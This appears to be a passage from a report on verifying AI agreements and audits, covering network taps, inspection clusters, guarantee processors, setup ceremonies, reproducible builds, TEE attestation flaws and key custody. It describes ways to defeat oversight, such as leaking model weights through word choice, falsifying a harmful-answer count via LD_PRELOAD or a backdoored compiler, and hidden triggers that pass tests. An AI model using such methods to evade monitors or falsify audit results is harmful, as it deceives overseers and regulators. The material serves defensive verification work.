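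These taps sit only on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. They don't prevent a forbidden training run inside, but they should make it hard to get the results out. The biggest remaining gap is in the AI's answers. If re-runs tolerate small differences in wording, the laboratory can use its choice of words as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this code could carry about 0.1 bits per token. A fleet of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring re-runs to match exactly would close this gap too.

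Nobody has yet tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 2,500 times too slow for a typical data centre cable, although other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at full speed. The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the cables, so guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden radio transmitters and signals sent through the power lines.

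### A facility with three sets of machines

For the evaluation, Cankaya proposes placing at least three small clusters of computers in the laboratory's data centre, disconnected from outside networks. The laboratory, the inspectors and a third party each supply one. All three clusters receive the same data, check it against the hashes, repeat the computation and apply the treaty's rules. A verdict leaves the facility only if all three produce the same one, and both sides receive identical copies.

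Suppose the laboratory recorded the permitted model's name next to answers from the forbidden one. The inspectors' cluster runs the permitted model and gets different answers. Even if the laboratory's cluster falsely reports a match, the two clusters' reports conflict, so the check produces no verdict and an investigation begins. The laboratory can obstruct the check, but it can't get a false pass without corrupting the inspectors' machines.

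Secrecy is harder to protect, because the inspectors' cluster has to work with the laboratory's weights and its users' data. Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits could matter, since a sabotaged machine might send out part of a secret key. The machine could also signal one bit through a deliberate mismatch, so the two sides need a limit on unexplained failures.

The inspectors may not fully trust their own AI chips either, because such chips are too complicated to secure. Cankaya therefore pairs each fast chip with a small security component that its owner made at home and can check thoroughly. The component sends the inputs to the fast chip but withholds the laboratory's claimed output, then compares the two outputs itself, so a sabotaged chip can't simply repeat the claimed one. The laboratory could still try to hide its claimed output in the inputs, but using chips from several makers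 would make this harder.

In this system, both sides have to accept the splitters, the enclosures and the guards, but they don't need a chip that both accept. The drawback is that each state has to make its own security components. Cankaya wants to deploy the system within weeks or months, using existing parts. But according to the same paper, securing the processors in fibre-optic equipment takes years, even when only one side has to trust them. The schedule therefore looks realistic only for states that have already secured these processors.

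Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the facility. Cankaya estimates that 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips could make about 11,000 zkLLM proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof passed, the inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. Switching to proofs would remove the inspectors' machines from the building, but the proofs would again cover an integer copy of the model.

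### The precedent of warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. They can confirm that a warhead is real by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore built devices that analyse the measurement in isolation and show the inspector only a yes or a no. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that it won't accept a fake.

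Cankaya describes two systems, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect completely. TRIS used custom circuits for one task, analysing a compressed radiation spectrum. Both support the idea of a closed facility with a very small output. But according to Cankaya, three decades of research have produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. This is a strong reason not to expect rivals to agree on a complex security processor.

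AI inspections are also harder than warhead inspections. The warhead device performs one fixed calculation on a small amount of data, but an AI facility has to run huge models and new tests. AI inspectors have to establish what thousands of machines did over months, rather than what one object is today. They also need many more verdicts, which could leak more information. At 300 a day, yes-or-no answers add up to about 110,000 bits a year, and an encryption key may have only 256. Deleting a forbidden model in front of inspectors also proves less than destroying a warhead, because the state may still have a copy.

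### A security processor beside every AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the trusted chip that Cankaya tries to avoid. In this design, often called flexHEG, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. The processor can sign a statement such as "this model gave 14 harmful answers" without revealing the weights or the prompts. If somebody opens the enclosure, it wipes the signing key and can permanently disable the AI chip.

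The processor's main advantage is that it collects evidence right beside the chip, so it can also monitor work that never leaves the building. Its owners can update the rules, and each update could require approval from several states. The processor could also block forbidden work before it starts, which taps can't do. But a state may hesitate to run its most important computers under a device that could stop them.

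Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor, so its design would be public. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests comparing the design with scans of randomly selected chips. It also suggests using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. That protects against one dishonest manufacturer, but two working together could approve a false statement.

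The enclosure has to withstand an attacker who owns the machine, which current TEEs fail to do. Petrie and Aarne found four small security devices on the market with the highest rating under an American standard for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. Checking past work requires less protection, because tampering only has to leave visible marks that inspectors look for.

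Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still listed it among mechanisms that need research and development, so that date now looks unachievable. Adding the processor to existing machines would be faster than waiting for new chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one such version in less than two years.

### Six layers, and chips that inspectors destroy

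Baker and colleagues don't choose a single device. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

If the laboratory ran its forbidden model at scale, the chips might use more power than its declared work could explain, or an employee might report it. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and a conspiracy of that size would be hard to keep secret. But a state can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people who know what a laboratory is doing.

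Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state scan every monitoring device and take a random sample apart. Petrie and colleagues propose the same kind of destructive inspection for the parts of flexHEG. The formula for sampled records applies here too. If 1 percent of the devices contain a hidden transmitter, destroying 300 has about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one. If only one device in 10,000 has a transmitter, the chance falls to 3 percent, and one may be enough to steal a model. Destructive inspection also cannot detect sabotage as subtle as a change in the silicon's impurities.

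| Proposal | Electronics both sides must trust | Stated readiness | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's low-trust system | None | Working draft | Target of under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% |
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Several years of work; 3.7 to 7.9 years before AI chips with built-in processors replace today's | Acceptable increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, 20% with strong political support |
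| Six layers | Depends on the layer | Layers that rely on people need little preparation; technical layers need significant research | No total; replacing 4 million insecure AI chips would cost about $120 billion |

The percentages are goals or rough guesses about what owners would accept, and nobody has measured the cost of a working system. If a treaty started soon, states would have to rely mainly on people to verify it. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, and Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors better access can often make up for missing technology.

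### Computing on secret shares

Secret sharing would let two rivals run a test on their own machines, without a shared facility or a chip maker they both trust. The strength of the protection depends on how many parties must be honest.

With an honest majority, three parties could share the secret number 14 as points on a line. If the line is 14 + 6x, they receive 20, 26 and 32. In the modular arithmetic that real systems use, one point reveals nothing, but any two parties can reconstruct the line and find 14, so two dishonest parties can steal the secret. If one party alters its point, the three no longer lie on a line, and the others can tell that somebody cheated, though not who. This redundancy keeps the protocols relatively efficient, but the rivals have to find a third party that neither could win over.

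Other protocols need only one honest party. Every share is necessary to recover the secret, so a state that guards its own shares is safe even if all the others conspire. This suits two rivals, since each has to trust only itself. But there are no spare shares to reveal cheating, so the parties have to attach secret tags to their numbers, like the tags in proofs for a single verifier. Preparing these tags takes much more work. Any party can also halt the computation, so the treaty should count an unfinished test as a failure.

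Both kinds of protocol need a lot of communication because of multiplication. In the earlier example, the first party held 61 and the second held 53, which add up to a number ending in 14. Suppose they also hold 40 and 63 as their shares of 3. To add the two secret numbers, each party can add its own two shares without communicating. But the product (61 + 53) × (40 + 63) includes 61 × 63 and 53 × 40, and each party holds only one factor of each. They have to exchange disguised messages to compute these terms, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

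Rajore and colleagues measured 39 gigabytes of communication per item. At that rate, 100 items would take 3.9 terabytes, or about 52 minutes on a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If each measured item took a single pass through the model, 100 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 780 terabytes, or a week on the same link. Rivals might accept that wait for an important test, but the protocol doesn't protect against a cheating party, and adding that protection would increase the communication needed.

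Training on secret shares is much less feasible. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, who built ZKAUDIT, estimate that training a network with only eight layers this way could take up to 5 petabytes of communication, which would occupy the same link for 46 days. Today's leading models are vastly larger. To check how a rival trained such a model, a state would still need records that the rival couldn't falsify and a place to re-run some of the recorded training.

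## How can auditors check the verification system itself?

An auditor needs only milliseconds to verify a proof that a model gave 5 harmful answers. Checking whether the system behind the proof is sound takes much longer, because the auditor has to check the setup ceremony, the software, the compiler that built it and the keys that sign the result. Many of these checks need only public files, so a regulator who distrusts the auditor can repeat them. In each check, though, the auditor eventually has to trust somebody.

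### Verifying a setup ceremony

RISC Zero publishes a procedure for checking the ceremony behind its Groth16 wrapper. The procedure follows Kobi Gurkan's list of ways a project could stage a ceremony while keeping a backdoor. The wrapper uses the BN254 curve, but the same steps work for ceremonies on other curves. The warning about BN254 applies to the wrapper even if its ceremony was flawless.

The auditor starts with the circuit, because a flawed circuit lets false claims pass even if the ceremony is perfect. RISC Zero's circuit is open source, and the company has published outside audits of it. *Verifying RISC Zero's Trusted Setup Ceremony* announced the end of the ceremony, with 238 contributions, before those audits were public. If an outsider had found a flaw then, the company would have had to repeat the whole second phase. An AI auditor should publish the reviews before holding the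 ceremony. Only specialists can review a circuit well, and even they miss flaws.

Next, the auditor matches the transcript to the circuit. The auditor compiles the circuit's source code with a stated version of the compiler and compares the hash of the result with a published one. The snarkjs toolkit then checks that the ceremony's final file belongs to this circuit and that every contribution builds on the one before. Anyone comfortable with a command line can do this on a computer with about 32 gigabytes of memory. These checks would expose a ceremony held for a different circuit, such as one that leaves out the check on the model's weights. But the snarkjs command assumes the first-phase parameters are valid, and RISC Zero's instructions include no step for verifying them, so the auditor has to do that separately.

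The auditor next checks the participants. Each contributor let the ceremony post an attestation, in this case a hash of their contribution, to their own GitHub account. The auditor compares these hashes with the ones in the transcript. A match ties a contribution to an account, though an organiser could have opened some of the accounts. Contributors can also delete or edit their attestations later. RISC Zero points out that a malicious contributor could do this to make a sound ceremony look bad, while an innocent one might just be tidying up. Either way, a contribution without its original attestation gives readers no extra assurance, so if 40 of the 238 original attestations were missing, the auditor should count 198 contributions. Asking some of the contributors with long public histories whether the hashes are theirs would add more confidence than counting accounts.

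The ceremony software also needs review, because a program that generates predictable shares or leaks them defeats the ceremony's purpose. RISC Zero used two open-source tools that had been tested in earlier ceremonies. Reviewers can read the code, but a website can serve different code to different visitors, so reviewers can't establish afterward what each contributor's browser ran.

An auditor also needs to extract the verification key from the ceremony's final file and compare it with the key in the software that readers use. This would have exposed the FoomCash defect, because no finished ceremony had produced FoomCash's key. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), which designs a Groth16 system for showing that a person wrote a text, proposes building the key into every copy of the verifier. The key is only 1.1 kilobytes, while the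 file that provers need is at least 27.4 megabytes. A built-in key is hard to swap later, but a wrong one would spread to every reader, so someone independent has to compare the keys before the software is released.

### Who should check the final parameters?

According to the 2017 paper on the Powers of Tau protocol, verifying a single update could take 55 minutes for parameters large enough for about two million multiplications. The coordinator was expected to do this, and anyone else could too. At 55 minutes each, verifying the 87 contributions to Zcash's first phase would take about 80 hours.

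Baghery (2025) argues in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* that this is not enough, and that either every user or every participant has to verify the final parameters. Suppose Bob was the only honest participant out of 87. A dishonest coordinator could throw away his contribution and publish parameters whose secret the other 86 can reconstruct. Bob would notice if he checked the parameters. If he doesn't, approval from the other 86 is no evidence that the parameters are safe, because those participants are cheating. Outsiders don't know which participant is honest, so they need to get confirmation from all 87 or do the check themselves.

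Nobody will get confirmation from everyone behind the 141,416 contributions to Ethereum's setup ceremony, so users have to check large ceremonies themselves. Few customers of an AI company will do this. If the auditor does it for them, they have to trust the auditor too, although a sceptical customer can still repeat the check.

Baghery makes verification faster by batching, which means testing many equations at once. The verifier multiplies each equation by its own random number before adding them together, because otherwise an error of 3 in one could cancel an error of −3 in another. With multipliers of 8 and 5, the two errors become 24 and −15, which no longer cancel. If a batch fails, a recursive version of the method helps find the bad contribution. Splitting a batch of 128 contributions in half, testing the halves and repeating with the bad half would isolate a single bad contribution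 in seven rounds. Baghery considers the faster method practical even for large ceremonies.

### Rebuilding the software

The auditor reads source code, but computers run a compiled program, and whoever compiled it could have added something. A reproducible build lets other people test for this. Its makers publish the source code, tools and settings, and anybody who follows the instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. The compiler may write the time or a folder name into the program, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to remove all such variation before a difference in the files' hashes suggests that someone added something.

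If five organisations rebuild the scoring program and each gets the published hash, readers no longer have to trust the one machine that built the official copy, because a cheating developer would need all five to stay quiet.

Rebuilding a program doesn't show that its source is free of malicious code. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression toolkit used across Linux. The release archive contained a malicious build script that was missing from the public code repository. Anybody who rebuilt the program from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Auditors should therefore also confirm that the compiled source code is the same code that people reviewed.

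### A public record of every version

A developer could give the auditor a clean program and run a different one for everybody else. Transparency logs make this harder. A log is a public list of hashes. Its operator can add entries, but nobody should be able to remove them. If readers' software refuses any program whose hash isn't in the log, the developer can't use a different version without leaving an entry that researchers can find.

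Many logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that hash-based proofs use for their commitments. The operator signs the root. A few hashes can prove that the tree contains a given entry, and a similarly short proof shows that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries. The operator could still keep two trees and show one to auditors and the other to customers. To catch this, auditors and customers have to compare roots, or independent witnesses have to sign each root.

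WhatsApp uses a simpler arrangement for its private AI processing, which summarises messages inside TEEs. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the user's phone checks that the server's software appears in a log run by the internet company Cloudflare. This log has no Merkle tree, so users depend more on Cloudflare to keep it complete. Outsiders can reduce that dependence by regularly saving their own copies of the entries.

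Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs behind the log entries. It keeps the models and their hidden instructions private and logs only their hashes. That may be acceptable for a system meant to keep messages secret, but an AI audit examines the model and its instructions. An outsider could learn from such a log when the instructions changed, but not whether the new ones tell the model to refuse more often. An auditor would need access to the private files or would have to repeat the test after every change.

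Even a complete log records only which software was in use. According to Gloria Z, attestation has the same limit, because users who confirm which code is running still have to work out whether it protects their data or stores all of it.

### What an outside review found in WhatsApp

Trail of Bits examined Meta's system before launch. The firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), also by the firm, describes the most instructive issues, including two that involved inputs the attestation didn't measure.

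Meta's system loaded environment variables after the chip had taken its measurement. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code before a program starts. A malicious insider could have used it to copy every message to a secret server while the attestation stayed valid. In an AI audit, the same method could replace the function that counts harmful answers with one that returns 5. Meta now rejects dangerous variables and restricts the characters the others may contain.

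The measurement also left out the hardware tables that the host supplies, so the host could have added a fake device with permission to read and write protected memory. Meta wrote a custom bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

Two other flaws concerned the attestation. The phone accepted the firmware version stated in the attestation report, although compromised firmware can report a false one. The phone now reads the version from AMD's signed certificate. The report also contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely from a fake server. Meta has since added a number from each user's connection, and it also publishes a list of authorised processors in the log.

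By launch, Meta had fixed 16 issues fully and 4 partly. It did not fix 8 less serious ones, for reasons that Trail of Bits published. Outsiders still found it hard to reproduce the system's software images completely. Trail of Bits thinks Meta could have caught many of the problems with negative testing, which means feeding a system malicious inputs and watching how it fails. AI auditors can use this method before the real test, for example by trying to make their own system report 5 for a model known to give 14.

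A review also covers only the software that existed at the time. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, so a year after a review it has released roughly 50 newer versions. The log lets outsiders count them and ask what changed.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a more troubling possibility in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and somebody usually builds it with an earlier copy of itself. Thompson's attack uses this in three steps:

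1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords and adds a secret password to it.
2. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code. Whenever it builds a new compiler, it adds both tricks to the result.
3. The attacker deletes the malicious lines from the source code. The compiled copy still carries the tricks and passes them on to every later version.

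Anyone who reads the source code of the password program or the compiler will now find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code of this kind.

In the running example, the compiler could recognise the scoring program and make it subtract nine from the count. Reproducible builds wouldn't reveal this, because every organisation that used the same compiler would get the same corrupted program, and even the same verification key, so their hashes would match.

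David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, described in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Suppose the auditor suspects compiler A and has an unrelated compiler, B. The auditor uses B to compile A's source code. The result, A1, contains different machine code from A because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave as A's source code specifies. The auditor then uses A1 to compile A's source code again and gets A2. Finally, the auditor uses A to compile its own source code and compares the output with A2. If A has no backdoor, the two files should be identical. If A carries Thompson's backdoor, its output will contain the backdoor and A2 won't, so the files will differ.

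The method requires reproducible builds, since a stray timestamp would also make the files differ. Compiler B can be slow or old, as long as it translates A's source code correctly and doesn't carry a matching backdoor. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. The auditor still has to trust the computers that run the comparison, but could reduce that risk by using machines from different makers.

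Auditors can sometimes avoid having to trust the compiler by proving facts about the finished machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as one reason to verify machine code directly. In October, his team published a computer-checked proof about a complete Linux program in x86 machine code, the kind that most servers run. Such a proof relies on a mathematical model of the processor, so its conclusion can still be wrong if the model contains a mistake or the chip behaves differently from the model.

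### Looking for mistakes in proof code

The software that makes and checks proofs is complicated, and AI now finds serious flaws in it. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) describes a critical flaw, CVE-2026-46669, in a code library for the zkVM OpenVM. The library checks pairings, which let a verifier compare products of encoded numbers.

A pairing check usually tests whether several results multiply to 1. Computing the full answer takes a lot of computation, so the library let the prover supply a scaling factor instead. It should have accepted only factors from a small, harmless set, but it didn't enforce this properly. Put simply, a prover whose results multiplied to 7 could supply a factor of one seventh and pass the check.

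An audit program that used the library to check a KZG commitment to the weights would have accepted a false opening, so the AI developer could have tested a different model than the one it had committed to. The proof system was sound, and programs that didn't use the library were unaffected. OpenVM's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.6.0.

The search shows that an AI review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. Chaliasos and Pham scanned OpenVM with Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, and later with the next version of each. The models rated several findings critical or high, but none was exploitable. A specialised system called zkao then found the real flaw in the library, which all four earlier scans had missed. Its scan took more than nine and a half hours, and people confirmed the result.

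Auditors can also compare several zkVMs. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* presents a tool that runs the same program on different zkVMs and on a trusted simulator, and reports any differences in the results. The tool found seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. In one, OpenVM read the wrong four bytes of memory when a program requested data at an unusual address. OpenVM's prover then failed to prove the run, so the bug could not lead to a proof of a false result.

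The tool has a second mode that tests whether a dishonest prover could cheat, which comparing honest runs can't reveal. It changes one step of a computation and checks whether an unmodified verifier still accepts the proof. In this mode, the tool reproduced a known flaw in RISC Zero's zkVM that had let a malicious prover forge what a program read from memory. RISC Zero fixed the flaw in version 3.0.5.

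The seven new bugs could have harmed honest developers instead. In some of them, a valid program ran correctly but nobody could make a proof for it. A developer who truthfully reported that a model gave 5 harmful answers might then look dishonest because they couldn't prove it. Formal verification of zkVMs has largely ignored this problem. According to zkSecurity, a project to verify the core of SP1 Hypercube proved that false claims couldn't pass but didn't address whether every true claim could, and a bug that blocked true claims went undetected.

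zkSecurity has also released instructions that help AI agents search Circom circuits, the type RISC Zero used. They found up to 66 of 70 known bugs when pointed at the faulty circuits, but no more than 40 of 56 when they had to search whole codebases. An auditor who doesn't know where to look is in the second situation.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of mistakes, and AI has made it much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A small, separate program checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

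The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, about two per library. Each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, but the proofs don't rule out other bugs. They also assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory.

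Most zkVMs also run RISC-V programs, so similar proofs could suit AI audits. They would rule out the kind of memory error behind the forged Google proof, but not logic errors. For example, a scoring program that printed 5 for every model would never crash and would still satisfy the property.

Google DeepMind proved more ambitious claims in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which verified the machine code of the reference software for Signal, a secure messaging protocol. The proofs cover properties that users care about, such as keeping old messages secret if somebody later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. People only have to trust the proof checker and about 26,000 lines that state the properties and model the processor. Those lines are 0.4 percent of the total, but still a lot to review.

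*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that, as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is stating what the software should do. For example, the developers of an audit program can specify precisely that its output must equal the number of answers marked harmful. But nobody can define "harmful" as precisely, so a classifier or a person has to decide which answers to mark.

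### Keeping a key safe instead of destroying it

At the end of an audit, the auditor signs the result. Anyone who steals the signing key can issue a report of 5 in the auditor's name, and if the auditor loses the key, new reports can't carry the signature readers know. A custody ceremony is a procedure for using such a key under divided control and, unlike a setup ceremony, it has to preserve the secret.

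The best-known example protects the internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Computers detect altered translations by checking a chain of digital signatures that begins with a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in secure hardware at two guarded sites in the United States. The hardware works only when at least three of a site's seven volunteers, all from outside ICANN, take part. About four times a year, the volunteers follow a published script to authorise the next set of working keys, while cameras broadcast the event.

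If each of the seven volunteers has an independent 10 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are is 2.6 percent, and they would still have to get past ICANN's staff, safes and guards. If each instead has an independent 10 percent chance of being unavailable, the chance that fewer than three can attend is about 0.02 percent. Requiring all seven would make theft much harder, but would leave the key unusable more than half the time.

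Custody has practical weaknesses too. In February 2020, a broken lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days. That April, because of the pandemic, volunteers sent ICANN their physical keys and watched the ceremony remotely. This kept the system running, but ICANN's staff temporarily held keys that outsiders were supposed to hold.

ICANN scheduled its latest change of root key for 11 October 2026. It created the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, which gave operators 21 months to install it on their computers. The first change, in 2018, came a year late because many systems didn't seem ready. An auditor faces the same problem on a smaller scale, since customers' software may recognise only the old key. The auditor should publish a new key well before switching to it and sign it with the old one.

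An AI auditor could invite a university, a consumer group and a regulator to provide some of the key holders. Recording every signed report in a transparency log would make it easier to notice a stolen key. Viewers of a custody ceremony can't see inside the hardware, so they have to trust that its maker left no way to copy the key. The key holders usually approve only a hash of the report and don't know whether 5 is the right count.

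### Checking the claim of 5

Suppose a developer submits a Groth16 proof that its model gave 5 harmful answers to the 100 prompts. The proof uses a curve other than BN254, and the true count is 14. An auditor could work through these checks:

| Check | Who can do it | What it could expose | Where trust begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the scoring program and the circuit, and try the program on answers that people have already judged | Specialists | A rule that misses nine harmful answers | The reviewers noticed every serious error, and the people judged well |
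| 2. Rebuild the program and the circuit, and test the compiler against an unrelated one | Skilled programmers | Hidden code that is missing from the source | The compilers and computers don't share a backdoor |
| 3. Verify both phases of the setup transcript | Anybody with a large computer | Parameters that the organiser made alone | In each phase, at least one participant deleted a secret share |
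| 4. Match the attestations and contact some participants | Anybody | Invented participants | The participants acted independently and are telling the truth |
| 5. Compare the ceremony's verification key with the one in the verifier | Anybody with a laptop | A key for another circuit, or an unfinished setup | Customers use the same verifier |
| 6. Look up the hashes of the program, the key and the weights in a public log | Anybody | A version that only the auditor has seen | The log's operator and witnesses are honest |
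| 7. Verify the proof | Anybody, in milliseconds | A count that differs from the program's output | The mathematics holds and the verifier has no bugs |
| 8. Sign the report in a custody ceremony | The key holders | A report that somebody else issued in the auditor's name | Too few holders collude, and the hardware hasn't leaked the key |

The first check deserves the most time, because checks 3 to 5 can all succeed while the scoring rule is wrong. If the rule misses nine harmful answers out of 14, a trial on 20 answers that people judged harmful should reveal about 13 misses. The trial can't replace reading the code, because a program with a hidden trigger could pass it.

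If the test runs in a TEE, the auditor replaces checks 3 to 5 and 7 with checks on the attestation's certificates, firmware version and freshness, and on every input that the measurement leaves out. The auditor still has to trust the chip maker and whoever holds the machine, since even destructive inspection of sample chips can't rule out the subtlest sabotage. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a TEE-based "verifiable clean room" from Tinfoil. They say that auditors will know they are testing the correct weights, but the attestation shows only that the weights match a hash.

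Auditors can also use the clean room to study what happens inside the model. The think tank Pour Demain used one to record the internal activity of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight protected GPUs. The protection slowed this work by 33 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use. Most of the extra delay arose because the recording tool makes the processor send the GPUs many more separate instructions, and the processor and GPUs have to encrypt what they exchange.
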